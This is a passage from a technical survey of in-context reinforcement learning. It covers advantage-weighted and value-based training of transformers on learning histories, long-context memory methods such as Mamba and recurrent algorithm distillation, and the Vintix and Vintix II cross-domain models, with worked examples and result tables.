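A poor history can still contain good actions, which a filter on whole histories throws away. The Decision Importance Transformer of Dong and colleagues works at the level of single actions. It has the architecture of DPT but uses the recorded actions as labels, and it counts some of them more than others:

L(θ) = − Σ exp(Â(s, a) / η) · log P_θ(a | s, D)

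The sum runs over the recorded states s and actions a, and D is the context. Â is the estimated advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the recorded policy would get on average from the same state. The constant η sets how strongly the weights depend on Â.

For example, suppose the recorded agents chose a good action 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the good action's return is higher by 1. Its advantage is then 0.8, and the bad action's is −0.2. With η = 1, the weights are 2.23 and 0.82, and the ideal model chooses the good action 40% of the time. With η = 0.5, the share rises to 65%. A smaller η moves the model further from the recorded behaviour, which helps if the estimates are accurate and hurts if they are not. An action that no agent took has a share of zero for any η.

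The advantage is hard to estimate because the data may contain only a few recordings of each task. Dong and colleagues train two additional transformers on all the recordings together. Using the earlier steps of the same recording, one estimates the value of a state and the other estimates the value of an action in that state. The advantage is the action's value minus the state's value. Both transformers are trained to predict the discounted rewards that the agent went on to collect, with an extra loss term that keeps successive estimates consistent.

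In a linear bandit with 20 arms, the trained model had lower regret online than UCB and Thompson sampling, and slightly higher regret than DPT with optimal labels. In Dark Room, the training recordings averaged less than 30% of the optimal return. On held-out goals, the model initially did worse than both algorithm distillation and DPT but overtook them within 40 episodes. A version without the weights performed poorly. However, as in noise distillation, the recordings mixed optimal moves with random ones, so they contained many good actions.

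The recordings for two continuous-control tasks came from the learning runs of soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, which made the test more realistic. The weighted model beat algorithm distillation on both tasks. DPT's optimal labels gave it a larger lead in the robot-arm task than in the simulated-runner task. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs recordings with reasonable rewards and that random behaviour alone would probably not be enough.

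Some tasks have no numerical reward from which to estimate an advantage. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replace rewards with judgements of which of two actions or recordings is better. Two of their training methods use neither rewards nor optimal labels. In bandits, navigation and continuous control, the researchers report performance comparable to that of models trained with rewards.

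### Planning with a learned model

Son and colleagues leave the learning histories as they are and change how the trained model chooses its actions. Their reasoning is that a slow source algorithm spoils the record of good decisions but not the record of how the environment responds. A step to the left has the same effect whether a beginner or an expert takes it. They add a second term to the imitation loss:

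L = L_imitation + λ · L_dynamics

The second term trains the same transformer to predict the reward, the next observation and the total reward until the end of the episode, given the context and an action. The constant λ balances the two terms.

To choose an action, the transformer proposes several candidates and predicts the outcome of each. It then proposes further actions from the predicted observations and keeps only the most promising sequences (beam search). The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again at the next step. In tasks with frequent, informative rewards, looking one step ahead was often enough.

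After a first success, a planner can go straight to the goal if the proposals include the right move and the model predicts the reward.

The source algorithm still affects the planner in two ways. The planner proposes actions by imitating the source, so it is unlikely to propose one that the source would almost never take. The model also learns to predict total reward from episodes in which the source chose the remaining actions, so it can undervalue a state that a better agent would exploit. This may be why filtering the histories raised the planner's return by 46% in Meta-World.

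### Learning values instead of copying actions

Value learning uses rewards directly in the training loss. Suppose one recording leads from A to B without a reward, and another leads from B to a reward of 1. Imitation learning gives the step from A to B no extra weight for leading toward the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning first assigns a value of 1 to the rewarded action at B, and then a value of 0.9 to the step from A. The agent can then combine the two recordings into a successful path that neither contains in full.

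Q-learning is difficult to use with stored data because it takes the highest estimate among all possible next actions, including ones that never occur in the data. If it overestimates such an action, no new experience corrects the error. Offline versions of the algorithm therefore lower the estimates for unrecorded actions or avoid using those estimates.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer of algorithm distillation but replaced its imitation loss with several kinds of value learning. They compared the methods on more than 150 datasets. In the grid worlds, they scored each method on held-out tasks by the area under its learning curve over 100 episodes. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates for actions missing from the data, scored 29% higher than algorithm distillation. Implicit Q-learning, which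 avoids evaluating such actions, scored 24% higher, and ordinary DQN 17% higher. Algorithm distillation had received more tuning than the other methods, which makes the result more convincing.

Value learning also needed fewer runs of the source algorithm. In Dark Key-to-Door, with enough training tasks, the value-based models did nearly as well with one history per task as with five, while algorithm distillation did clearly worse. The value-based models usually still outperformed algorithm distillation when Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the episodes, which removes the record of gradual improvement.

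On 1% of the trivial XLand dataset, implicit Q-learning reached an average return of 0.45 by the end of the test, compared with 0.21 for algorithm distillation. In earlier work by Nikulin and colleagues, algorithm distillation needed 100 times as much data to reach about 0.40.

Algorithm distillation sometimes did better than the offline methods. In the small Dark Room, it was slightly better with 20 or 40 training goals and one history per goal. In simulated robot control, it beat a value-learning method that had no protection against actions missing from the data, but two methods with such protection generally did better than algorithm distillation.

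Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine value learning with a weighted imitation loss in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*. The same transformer estimates the value Q of each action and the value V of each state, and also outputs a policy. The estimate of Q moves towards the reward plus the discounted V of the next state. V minimises

|ω − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q − V

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise, and ω is a constant between 0.5 and 1. If half of the recorded actions in a state have a Q of 1 and half have a Q of 0, then ω = 0.5 gives V = 0.5, the average. With ω = 0.9, V rises to 0.9. V therefore approximates the value of the best recorded action without using Q-values for unrecorded actions. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighted by exp((Q − V) / λ), where λ has the same function as η in the Decision Importance Transformer.

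The method also compresses the context. Before the main training, a separate network learns to summarise recent steps so that it can predict rewards and next states. These summaries replace the raw interactions in the context, and are meant to describe the task rather than the behaviour of the policy that collected the data.

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results on held-out tasks after training on data of mixed quality. Reach is a robot-arm task. In Cheetah-Vel, a simulated runner must match an unknown speed, and scores closer to zero are better. In Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot must move in an unknown direction.

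| Method | Dark Room | Reach | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 22.1 | 737 | −78.4 | 591 |
| Algorithm distillation | 42.7 | 739 | −67.4 | 215 |
| Decision Importance Transformer | 30.9 | 759 | −74.5 | 723 |
| Planning, Son and colleagues | 59.8 | 706 | −66.5 | 745 |
| Implicit Q-learning, Tarasov and colleagues | 60.1 | 773 | −56.5 | 713 |
| Scalable in-context Q-learning | 66.1 | 807 | −35.5 | 813 |

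Liu and colleagues describe the DPT baseline as simple behaviour cloning, so it lacked the optimal labels that DPT was designed for. Its low scores therefore don't count against the original method. The ranking of the other methods varies between tasks. Planning helped a great deal in Dark Room and Ant-Dir but did slightly worse than algorithm distillation in Reach. The Decision Importance Transformer did worse than algorithm distillation in Dark Room and Cheetah-Vel, contrary to what Dong and colleagues found in similar tasks.

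Value learning explains only part of the last method's lead. In Ant-Dir, adding only the compressed context to the DPT baseline raised the score from 591 to 784, while adding only value learning raised it to 694. In Reach and Cheetah-Vel, value learning contributed more.

### When a model exceeds its source

Zisman and colleagues tested how weak a demonstrator can be, using Dark Key-to-Door demonstrators that earned 50%, 30% and 15% of the maximum return of 2. The model clearly outperformed the 50% demonstrator. It also outperformed the 30% demonstrator but had trouble finding the door. With the 15% demonstrator, it learned to collect the key but failed to find the door. Zisman and colleagues think the data contained too few examples of an agent reaching the door.

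Tarasov and colleagues divided real learning histories into early, middle and late thirds. Trained on the early third alone, algorithm distillation never scored above 40% of an expert's level. The value-based models did much better, so the early episodes must have contained useful information that imitation failed to extract. Trained on the late third, where the behaviour was nearly expert, algorithm distillation was competitive. How well algorithm distillation can perform therefore depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour, while value learning depends more on whether successful steps occur anywhere in the data.

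Liu and colleagues compared trained models with the best return found anywhere in their training data. On the training tasks, models that only imitated never exceeded that return, but the version with value learning did. Noise distillation, which uses pure imitation, more than doubled its demonstrator's return in Dark Room. The two results are compatible because Zisman and colleagues compared their models with the demonstrator's average return, not its best. A Dark Key-to-Door demonstrator that averages 1.0 sometimes finds both the key and the door, so its best episodes already reach 2. A model can therefore double the average by repeating those episodes. Exceeding the best episode requires joining parts of different recordings or using labels from outside the recordings, as DPT does.

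Value learning is also limited by the recordings it learns from. It can join a path to the key with a path from the key to the door, but if no recording reaches the door, there is no reward to pass back along the path. State-action distillation avoids this problem by running new experiments from chosen states, including states next to the goal. With a fixed set of recordings, the only remedy is to collect more data.

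## Longer histories: state-space models and compressed memory

The length of a model's context limits how much of its own experience it can use on a new task, even with better training data. In the original grid worlds, the context had to span two to four episodes. Each step takes up three tokens, one each for the observation, the action and the reward, so four episodes of 50 steps take up 600 tokens. In the DMControl robot simulations, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, four episodes take up 12,000.

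In a standard transformer, every token attends to all earlier ones. Each attention head makes about 180,000 comparisons for 600 tokens and 72 million for 12,000, so a context 20 times as long needs 400 times as many comparisons. The transformer also has to store intermediate results for every token that later tokens may attend to. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a small three-layer transformer that needed 6 KB per step to keep its full history. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would fill about 5 GB in a day.

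### What a sliding window discards

Laskin and colleagues limited the computation by keeping only a sliding window of the most recent steps. The ideal model's mixture over tasks then depends only on the steps in that window. If a failure had ruled out a task, that task becomes possible again when the failure leaves the window.

This does little harm while the agent keeps repeating its discovery, as in Dark Room, but an interruption does more. Suppose a bandit player with a 50-step window has found the best of five arms and then spends 50 steps on something else. None of its pulls remain in the window, so it has to explore the arms again.

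### Replacing attention with Mamba

State-space models avoid the growing cost by carrying a summary of fixed size from one step to the next. For a single input channel, the update is

h_k = A · h_{k−1} + B · x_k

y_k = C · h_k

where x_k is the input at step k, h_k is the internal state and y_k is the output. Each step costs the same however long the history is, so the total cost grows in proportion to the length. The matrix A controls how quickly old information fades. If A is the single number 0.9, only 0.5% of an input's effect on the state remains after 50 steps. If A is 0.99, 61% remains.

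Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, makes the rate of fading depend on the current input. A simplified version with one number as its state is

h_k = e^(−Δ) · h_{k−1} + (1 − e^(−Δ)) · x_k

where the network calculates Δ from the input. If a rewarded step produces Δ = 2, the new input replaces 86% of the old state. If the unrewarded steps that follow each produce Δ = 0.001, 82% of the stored value remains 200 steps later. The drawback is that the model can't look back at a step that left no trace in the state, whereas a transformer can look up any step in its context.

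Beaussant and Mounsif trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size on the same learning histories from four simulated robot tasks. Both had 6 million weights in the simplest task and 12 to 14 million in the others. The researchers encoded each step as a single token, which cut the context to a third of its usual length. They tested contexts from a few episodes up to a complete learning history. With some episodes skipped, a complete history had up to 25,000 steps in the reaching task and up to 50,000 in the others.

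The table compares the two models on unseen tasks, using each model's best context length. Beaussant and Mounsif present the gains as learning curves, so the table gives only the rough size of the gains.

| Task | What the agent must discover | Steps per episode | Training tasks | Mamba's advantage | Best context for Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-Goal | target position for a two-link arm | 50 | 70 | small | short |
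| Pusher-Goal | positions of a cylinder and its destination | 100 | 35 | larger | full history, though short contexts also did well |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | desired running speed | 200 | 15 | small | full history |
| Ant-Dir | desired running direction | 200 | 30 | larger | longest |

Mamba did better than the transformer in all four tasks and needed less tuning. In Ant-Dir, the transformer did worse than every other method in the comparison. Mamba also reached higher final returns in all four tasks than MACAW, another method that trains on stored data, although MACAW had much less data than in its original experiments. Mamba beat MQL, which has live access to the training tasks, in two of the four.

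The benefit of a long context was clearest in Half-Cheetah-Vel, where only the full history produced effective learning. This is surprising because the reward in the usual version of this task depends on how far the runner's speed is from the target speed, so a few steps at different speeds should be enough to identify the task. With shorter contexts, the models tried to solve the task immediately and then stopped improving.

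This may be because a full history, unlike a random short stretch, always starts with an untrained agent, so a model trained on full histories learns to explore first. The results in Pusher-Goal fit this explanation. Short-context models nearly solved new tasks from the first episode, while the full-history model seemed to explore more and ended with a higher return.

*Decision Mamba* (2024) reports the opposite ranking on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Replacing the transformer in algorithm distillation with Mamba cut training time by 18% to 23%, but lowered the average score from 82.84 to 76.97 on a scale where 100 is expert level. Each D4RL dataset covers a single task with a fixed goal, so this comparison measures how well the models imitate and improve on recorded behaviour, but provides little evidence about how they discover an unknown task.

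The same study also combined Mamba with a transformer. Mamba reads a thinned-out record of several episodes and outputs a subgoal, and the transformer uses the subgoal and the latest steps to choose the next 10 to 20 actions. This hybrid scored 87.53 on D4RL and, in tests on long tasks, ran up to 28 times as fast as the transformer baselines.

### Compressing old interactions

Recurrent algorithm distillation keeps the transformer but gives it a compressed memory. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, divide the context into an exact record of recent steps and a fixed number of learned memory tokens. A memory token is a list of 64 numbers and doesn't correspond to any particular step. In their bandit experiment, the recent record holds up to 50 steps and the memory has 15 tokens. The procedure on a new task is:

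1. The model chooses each action from the memory, the recent record and the current observation. The memory starts out empty.
2. When the recent record reaches 50 steps, a second transformer compresses it together with the existing memory. Fifteen learned query tokens gather information from this input through attention and produce a candidate for the new memory.
3. A gate mixes the candidate with the old memory. The first time, there is no old memory and the candidate takes its place.
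4. The program deletes all but the last five steps of the recent record, and the model continues acting.

The gated update is

z_new = (1 − g) ⊙ z + g ⊙ (c + δ)

where z is the old memory, c is the candidate and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. The network calculates the gate g, with values between 0 and 1, and the correction δ, with values between −1 and 1, from z and c:

g = σ(W_g [z, c] + b_g)

δ = tanh(W_δ [z, c] + b_δ)

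Suppose one number in the memory is 0.8, the candidate is 0.1 and the correction is 0.1. With g = 0.05, the new value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so the memory hardly changes. With g = 0.9, the new value is 0.26, and most of the old content is gone. A well-trained gate should stay nearly closed when the recent steps contain nothing useful.

The compressor first learns to produce tokens from which another transformer can reconstruct the original steps. The policy, compressor and gate then train together to predict the source algorithm's actions. Errors in later predictions also change how earlier steps are compressed, which favours information that affects future actions over information that only helps reconstruct the past.

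In Dark Room, this gate gave better results than replacing the memory outright, adding the candidate to it, or using the old memory to scale the candidate.

### A bandit with an interruption

The delayed bandit tests whether a model retains what it learned before an interruption. Ma and colleagues ran UCB on 1,000 training bandits. Each record contains 50 pulls, then 50 distractor steps with random actions and no reward, and then 50 more pulls on the same bandit. UCB ignored the distractor steps, so it resumed with everything it had learned from the first 50 pulls.

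They trained three models on these records and tested them on 100 new bandits. Two used ordinary algorithm distillation, one with a window of 50 steps and the other with 300. The third was the recurrent model, which had up to 50 recent steps and its 15 memory tokens. The table shows how the models behaved when the interruption was shorter or longer than in training.

| Distractor steps | 50-step window | 300-step window | Recurrent model |
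|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned well | learned well | learned well |
| 50, as in training | explored again | kept what it had learned | kept what it had learned |
| 100 | explored again | much worse | close to UCB |
| 200 | explored again | much worse | close to UCB |

Without an interruption, the short window was sufficient even though it covered only half the run. Recent pulls of a good arm were evidently enough for the model to keep choosing well. After 50 distractor steps, the window contained no real pulls.

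The long window failed for a different reason. With 200 distractor steps, the whole run is 50 + 200 + 50 = 300 steps, so every earlier pull was still in the context. But the training records had only 150 steps, and the transformer learns a separate encoding for each position, so the encodings for later positions were never trained. This probably explains why the model could no longer use the earlier pulls. The recurrent model's input never gets longer than in training. It only has to update its memory more often, six times in the longest test compared with at most three in a training record.

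With 50 distractor steps, regret over the 100 real pulls started at about 33 before training, which is the expected regret from choosing at random among five arms whose mean rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training reduced the long-window model's regret to 6.9. The short-window model learned faster at first but levelled off at a higher regret, and was overtaken by the long-window model after 25,000 to 30,000 updates. The recurrent model did about as well as the long-window model, but needed around 60,000 updates, plus 20,000 to train the compressor.

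Two features of the test made it easier for the recurrent model. The observation marks each distractor, so the model doesn't have to infer which steps to ignore. The first compression also happens right after the 50th pull, when the recent record contains all the real pulls and nothing else. Unmarked interruptions at random times would be a harder test of the gate.

### Grid worlds and robot arms

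In Dark Room, ordinary algorithm distillation had a context of 80 steps, or four episodes. The recurrent model kept at most 25 recent steps and 15 memory tokens. It earned more reward on average than algorithm distillation, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) and the in-context decision transformer, which conditions its actions on a desired return.

In Dark Key-to-Door, it again did better than algorithm distillation, but DPT and the in-context decision transformer scored higher. Both use extra information (optimal actions and desired returns) that, as Ma and colleagues note, is usually unavailable. Their own model imitates a weak PPO source with learning histories of only 1,000 steps (20 episodes) each, and a better memory can't make up for how rarely that source took good actions.

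The recurrent policy's advantage over algorithm distillation in Dark Key-to-Door may also come partly from longer training. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of updates, it trained on four times as many sequences there, not counting the first stage. In Dark Room, both policies trained on the same number.

The Meta-World experiments used robot-arm tasks with episodes of 100 steps. For each type of task, the models trained on 50 arrangements of objects and goals and were tested on 50 others. The recurrent model used a quarter of algorithm distillation's context length but generally matched its success rate, and exceeded it in tasks such as reaching and pushing.

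Ma and colleagues also measured how many millions of arithmetic operations each action required.

| Environment | Algorithm distillation | Recurrent model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed bandit, 50-step window | 59.8 | 43.0 | 28% |
| Delayed bandit, 300-step window | 263.4 | 43.0 | 84% |
| Dark Room | 144.8 | 27.8 | 81% |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 203.4 | 85.9 | 58% |
| Meta-World | 1,840 | 130.6 | 93% |

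The recurrent model needed less computation than even the 50-step window, because its recent record shrinks to five steps after every compression and is full only briefly. Among the larger environments, the reduction was smallest in Dark Key-to-Door, because the model needed 60 memory tokens and a longer recent record to preserve the environment's rare rewards.

These savings apply only when the model acts. Training takes more work because errors have to pass back through multiple memory updates. Ma and colleagues say the stability of this process is the method's main limitation. In the grid worlds and Meta-World, they passed errors back through only the last five or six updates and started training with sequences that needed few compressions.

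### Length of the history and the information in it

The information an agent needs can be much smaller than its history. Dark Room has 81 possible goals, so log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits are enough to identify the task. The 6,561 tasks in Dark Key-to-Door require 12.7 bits. In a five-armed bandit with normally distributed noise, the agent needs only ten numbers, a pull count and a reward total for each arm. A model that imitates a source algorithm also needs some estimate of how far learning has progressed.

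Wang and colleagues tested how small a memory can be. Their transformer keeps up to 32 recent steps exactly and rewrites a short summary of everything earlier whenever this record is full. They trained it by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so the results concern memory in general, not algorithm distillation. Training runs lasted 500 steps in an 8 × 8 version of Dark Key-to-Door, and the longest tests lasted 4,000 steps with the key and door in the same places. The table gives the number of doors reached.

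| Memory | First 500 steps | Last 500 of 4,000 steps | Storage after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-token summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 250 KB |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 3 KB |
| Full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 MB |
| Growing series of summaries | 29.6 | 10.6 | 3.2 MB |
| Last 40 steps | 24.1 | 4.9 | 246 KB |

A single summary token worked about as well as sixteen, with 45.3 doors in the last 500 steps compared with 45.9. The summary stored the key's position, which could be recovered with a simple linear formula. Agents also used this stored position. When an agent's summary was replaced with one from a different room, the agent tended to go to where the key was in that other room.

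The full-history model did worse than the summary model even though it had access to every earlier step, much like the long-window model in the delayed bandit. Both had to handle contexts longer than any in training. The model with the 40-step window also had to use positions it was not trained on, so forgetting may not be the only reason its performance collapsed.

*Memo* (2025) adds new summary tokens for each segment of experience and keeps the old ones, so its memory grows. Wang and colleagues report that this design did better than a fixed-size memory in *Memo*'s own experiments but worse in their longer tests. The best design may therefore depend on how far a run extends beyond the training length.

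Old information can also become misleading. When Wang and colleagues moved the key and door every 500 steps without clearing the memory, the summary model averaged 9.4 doors per new layout, while the full-history model averaged 0.8. Even the summary model recovered in only about a third of the layouts.

An agent can also use old experience without a long context by searching an external store. When Schmied and colleagues enlarged Dark Room to 40 × 20 squares with 800-step episodes, their retrieval model still outperformed algorithm distillation and DPT, which barely improved. The retrieval model also trained almost seven times as fast. Its final return was still below the optimum, because remembering past steps doesn't give the agent a systematic way to search a large room.

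Training may still require long histories even when acting does not, because the histories have to show the source agent's progress. In the last stage of Ma and colleagues' Dark Room training, a quarter of the sequences involved nine or more compressions. Each of these sequences covers at least 205 steps, or just over ten episodes, although the model's recent record never holds more than 25 of those steps.

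## Vintix and Vintix II: robots, buildings and driving

Most of the experiments so far trained a separate model for each family of tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, used algorithm distillation to train a single model on several kinds of simulated robots and on industrial control. Their follow-up, *Vintix II* (April 2026), switched to the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) and added buildings, driving and other domains. Even the larger of the two datasets has less than a hundredth as many steps as XLand-100B, but its tasks differ far more from one another.

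### Algorithm distillation in four domains

Vintix was trained on 87 tasks and 222.7 million steps. Eleven tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which bodies walk, swim or balance. Another 45 use a robot arm in Meta-World, and 15 use a pair of robotic hands in Bi-DexHands. The other 16 come from Industrial-Benchmark, which simulates the control of gas and wind turbines at different operating levels, called setpoints. The training histories are artificial and were made by noise distillation from one demonstrator per task.

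The transformer has 332 million weights. Each step takes one token, so the context of 8,192 tokens holds about 82 episodes in Meta-World, where episodes last 100 steps, but only eight in the MuJoCo tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

Because different bodies have different numbers of sensors and joints, the model has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share a format. It receives the identity of the group but not of the task. All the Meta-World tasks belong to one group, so the model has to infer the task from its observations and context. In MuJoCo, nearly every body has its own format, so the group alone usually identifies the task.

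Vintix trains with a squared-error loss, so its ideal prediction is an average, as in the earlier pricing example. Suppose the demonstrator would push with a force of 0.8, and noise makes up half of the recorded action. The noise averages zero, so the ideal model outputs a force of 0.4. As the context becomes more like the later parts of a history, the model outputs a larger share of the demonstrator's force. It never reproduces the noise, so it has no random variation to explore with.

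### Improvement on the training tasks

Polubarov and colleagues scale every score so that random behaviour gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Starting from an empty context, Vintix improved over successive episodes in all four domains and came close to the demonstrators. It levelled off at 0.97 in MuJoCo and 0.95 in Meta-World. A model with the same architecture trained only on expert behaviour reached about 0.8 in both.

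Expert distillation did far better here than in Dark Room, probably because observations in these tasks contain much more information about what to do. The remaining gap may be partly because expert data lacks examples of recovering from mistakes. Noise distillation provides these examples by pushing the demonstrator off course.

A version of Vintix trained without rewards ended with lower performance in both domains and improved more slowly in Meta-World. The full model therefore uses rewards, but the test doesn't show how. It could use them to assess whether its last attempt went well, or only to identify which of the 87 training tasks it is doing.

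### Altered conditions and unfamiliar tasks

Vintix performed well when familiar tasks changed slightly. The researchers raised or lowered gravity in MuJoCo by 10% and increased the viscosity of the surrounding medium. The model still came close to the demonstrators' performance but needed more episodes. After training on Industrial-Benchmark setpoints from 0 to 75, it scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on setpoints from 80 to 100.

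Vintix mostly failed on new kinds of task. Polubarov and colleagues report two successes, reaching 47% of the demonstrator's level for unlocking a door in Meta-World and 31% for opening one inward in Bi-DexHands, but their table of average scores gives only 0.21 for the unlocking task. Vintix was no better than random at picking objects out of a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. The researchers conclude that the model can't yet handle significantly new tasks, and point out that even grid-world studies used many more tasks than Vintix's 87.

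### What changed in Vintix II

Polubarov and colleagues presented Vintix II at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its contexts still come from noise distillation, but the model is now trained to predict the demonstrator's action in a separately chosen query state.

| | Vintix | Vintix II |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | next action in an artificial learning history | demonstrator's action in the query state |
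| Training tasks | 87 in 4 domains | 209 in 10 domains |
| Training data | 222.7 million steps | 709.7 million steps |
| Weights | 332 million | 928 million |
| Sequence length | 8,192, in order | 4,096, shuffled in training |
| Output | one fixed prediction | a random draw from a distribution |
| Meta-World goals | could move between episodes | stayed in place throughout a run |

The difference in size is partly due to the number of formats. Sixteen transformer layers with an embedding size of 1,536 hold about 450 million weights, so roughly half of the model must be input and output networks. The shared transformer is less than twice as large as the one in Vintix.

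### Producing continuous actions

In a grid world, the model can assign a probability to each of five moves. A robot's joint can apply any force within a range, so the model needs another way to represent uncertainty. A common choice is a Gaussian, for which the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation.

Suppose the context leaves two tasks equally likely, and the best force is −0.8 in one and 0.8 in the other. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its most probable force is 0, which is wrong in both tasks, and only about 12% of its draws fall within 0.1 of either correct force. A posterior sampler would choose each correct force half the time. A model trained with squared error, as Vintix is, would always output 0.

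Vintix II uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into suitable actions. For each training example, the program draws a starting value x₀ from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the starting value with the demonstrator's action a*:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · a*

The output network receives x_t, t and the transformer's summary of the context and query state. It learns to predict a* − x₀, the direction from the noise to the action. If x₀ is −0.4, a* is 0.8 and t is 0.25, the mixture x_t is −0.1 and the target is 1.2. The loss is still a squared error, but averaging no longer merges the two possible actions.

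To act, the model draws a new starting value and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 in 32 small steps. In training, the starting value is unrelated to the action, so the first predicted direction points towards the average action, 0. At t = 0.5, 72% of the training mixtures with a value of 0.3 led to the action 0.8, so the model increases the value slightly. At t = 0.8, a value of 0.4 almost certainly belongs to the action 0.8, so the predicted direction points straight to 0.8. Positive starting values therefore end at 0.8 and negative ones at −0.8, so the model chooses each force half of the time.

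Polubarov and colleagues suspect that Gaussian outputs limited the performance of earlier continuous-action versions of DPT. They did not train a Gaussian version of Vintix II, so the size of the benefit of replacing them is unknown.

A DPT with flow matching still has the basic DPT's weakness in tasks that need a long series of consistent actions, because it samples a new action at every step. Action sequences that look purposeful must therefore come from what the model observes along the way.

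### Variations on known tasks and tasks of a new kind

Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on 46 held-out tasks and on altered versions of the 11 MuJoCo tasks. In offline deployment, the context contained 2,500 steps of demonstrations by an agent that could already do the task, while in online deployment it started empty. The table gives the lowest and highest task scores in each domain, rounded as in the paper.

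| Domain | How the held-out tasks differ from training | With demonstrations | From an empty context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | altered gravity and viscosity | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | higher setpoints | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CityLearn (energy use in homes) | last two months of a year of data | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | same buildings, different weather | 0.7 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 1.2 |
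| MetaDrive (driving) | new road layouts | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | another aircraft, cable and equation | 1.0 | −4.5 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | new manipulation tasks | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Bi-DexHands (two hands) | new manipulation tasks | −1.2 to 0.3 | −1.3 to 0.3 |
| Kinetix (two-dimensional machines) | new machines and goals | −0.1 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 |
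| HumEnv (humanoid body) | new poses and movements | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The test tasks in the first five domains are variations on known tasks, while those in the last four are of a new kind. ControlGym falls in between because its held-out systems follow different equations, but most are similar to systems in the training data.

The domain scores the paper highlights are all from the upper part of the table. With demonstrations, Vintix II reached 102% of the demonstrator's level in MetaDrive, 100% in ControlGym, 92% in SinerGym and 78% in CityLearn. These are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results.

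A model can do well on a variation without learning during the test. In MetaDrive, only three demonstrators drove on all the maps, one of them a fixed set of rules. A model that copies these drivers accurately should handle a new layout of familiar curves and junctions without any context. The score of 102% is therefore weak evidence that Vintix II learns from experience, although it is good evidence that the model learned to drive.

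On CityLearn, the behaviour Vintix II learned in training carried over only partly to new months. It scored 1.0 in every training month and 0.8 in every held-out month, with or without demonstrations. The demonstrator used an optimiser to calculate the best schedule for a whole month. The model may have memorised much of these schedules for the training months, whose data repeat in every episode, but it had no access to future demand in a new month.

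### Imitating demonstrations

Demonstrations made a large difference on the five new Meta-World tasks, known as the ML45 test set. Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher with 2,500 steps of demonstrations than Vintix did with 5,000. The next table shows the individual tasks, along with four from Bi-DexHands.

| New task | Vintix, empty context | Vintix II, empty context | Vintix II, with demonstrations |
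|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | −0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lock a door | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlock a door | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Insert an object by hand | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Two hands: close a door outward | −1.27 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Two hands: open a door inward | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two hands: open a door outward | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two hands: use a kettle | −0.99 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

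With demonstrations in its context, Vintix II nearly matched the demonstrator on three of the five arm tasks and failed completely on the other two. This imitation is impressive because the model had never trained on these tasks and its weights stayed fixed. But the demonstrations included the successful actions, so the model could have reached these scores without using the rewards.

The 17-point gain over Vintix on Bi-DexHands is much less impressive. Vintix II still didn't score above 0.3 on any task, and most of the improvement comes from the kettle task, where Vintix did worse than random and Vintix II no longer does.

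Scores rose in Meta-World, Industrial-Benchmark and SinerGym as the demonstrations in the context grew from 500 to 4,000 steps. Scores in the other domains stayed about the same.

### Learning from an empty context

When Vintix II starts with an empty context, it has to improve through its own actions and rewards. Polubarov and colleagues report that in eight of the ten domains it performed about as well this way as it did with demonstrations, and that it did worse in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands.

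Equal scores are weak evidence of success when both are low. In HumEnv, the model failed at every held-out task with or without demonstrations. The domain averages also hide some large differences. On a ControlGym task that involves controlling a system described by the Schrödinger equation, the model matched the demonstrator when it had demonstrations, but without them it scored −4.5, far below random behaviour.

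On the new manipulation tasks, Vintix II was hardly better than Vintix when both started from an empty context. Only door locking improved clearly, from 0.35 to 0.6. Vintix II therefore improved greatly at imitation on these tasks but barely at learning from reward.

Meta-World's training tasks are a more favourable test of learning from reward. Vintix II had trained on these tasks, but the test placed the goals in positions that never occurred in training. This is similar to Dark Room, where only the goal's location is new. Starting from an empty context, Vintix II reached a domain score of 85%.

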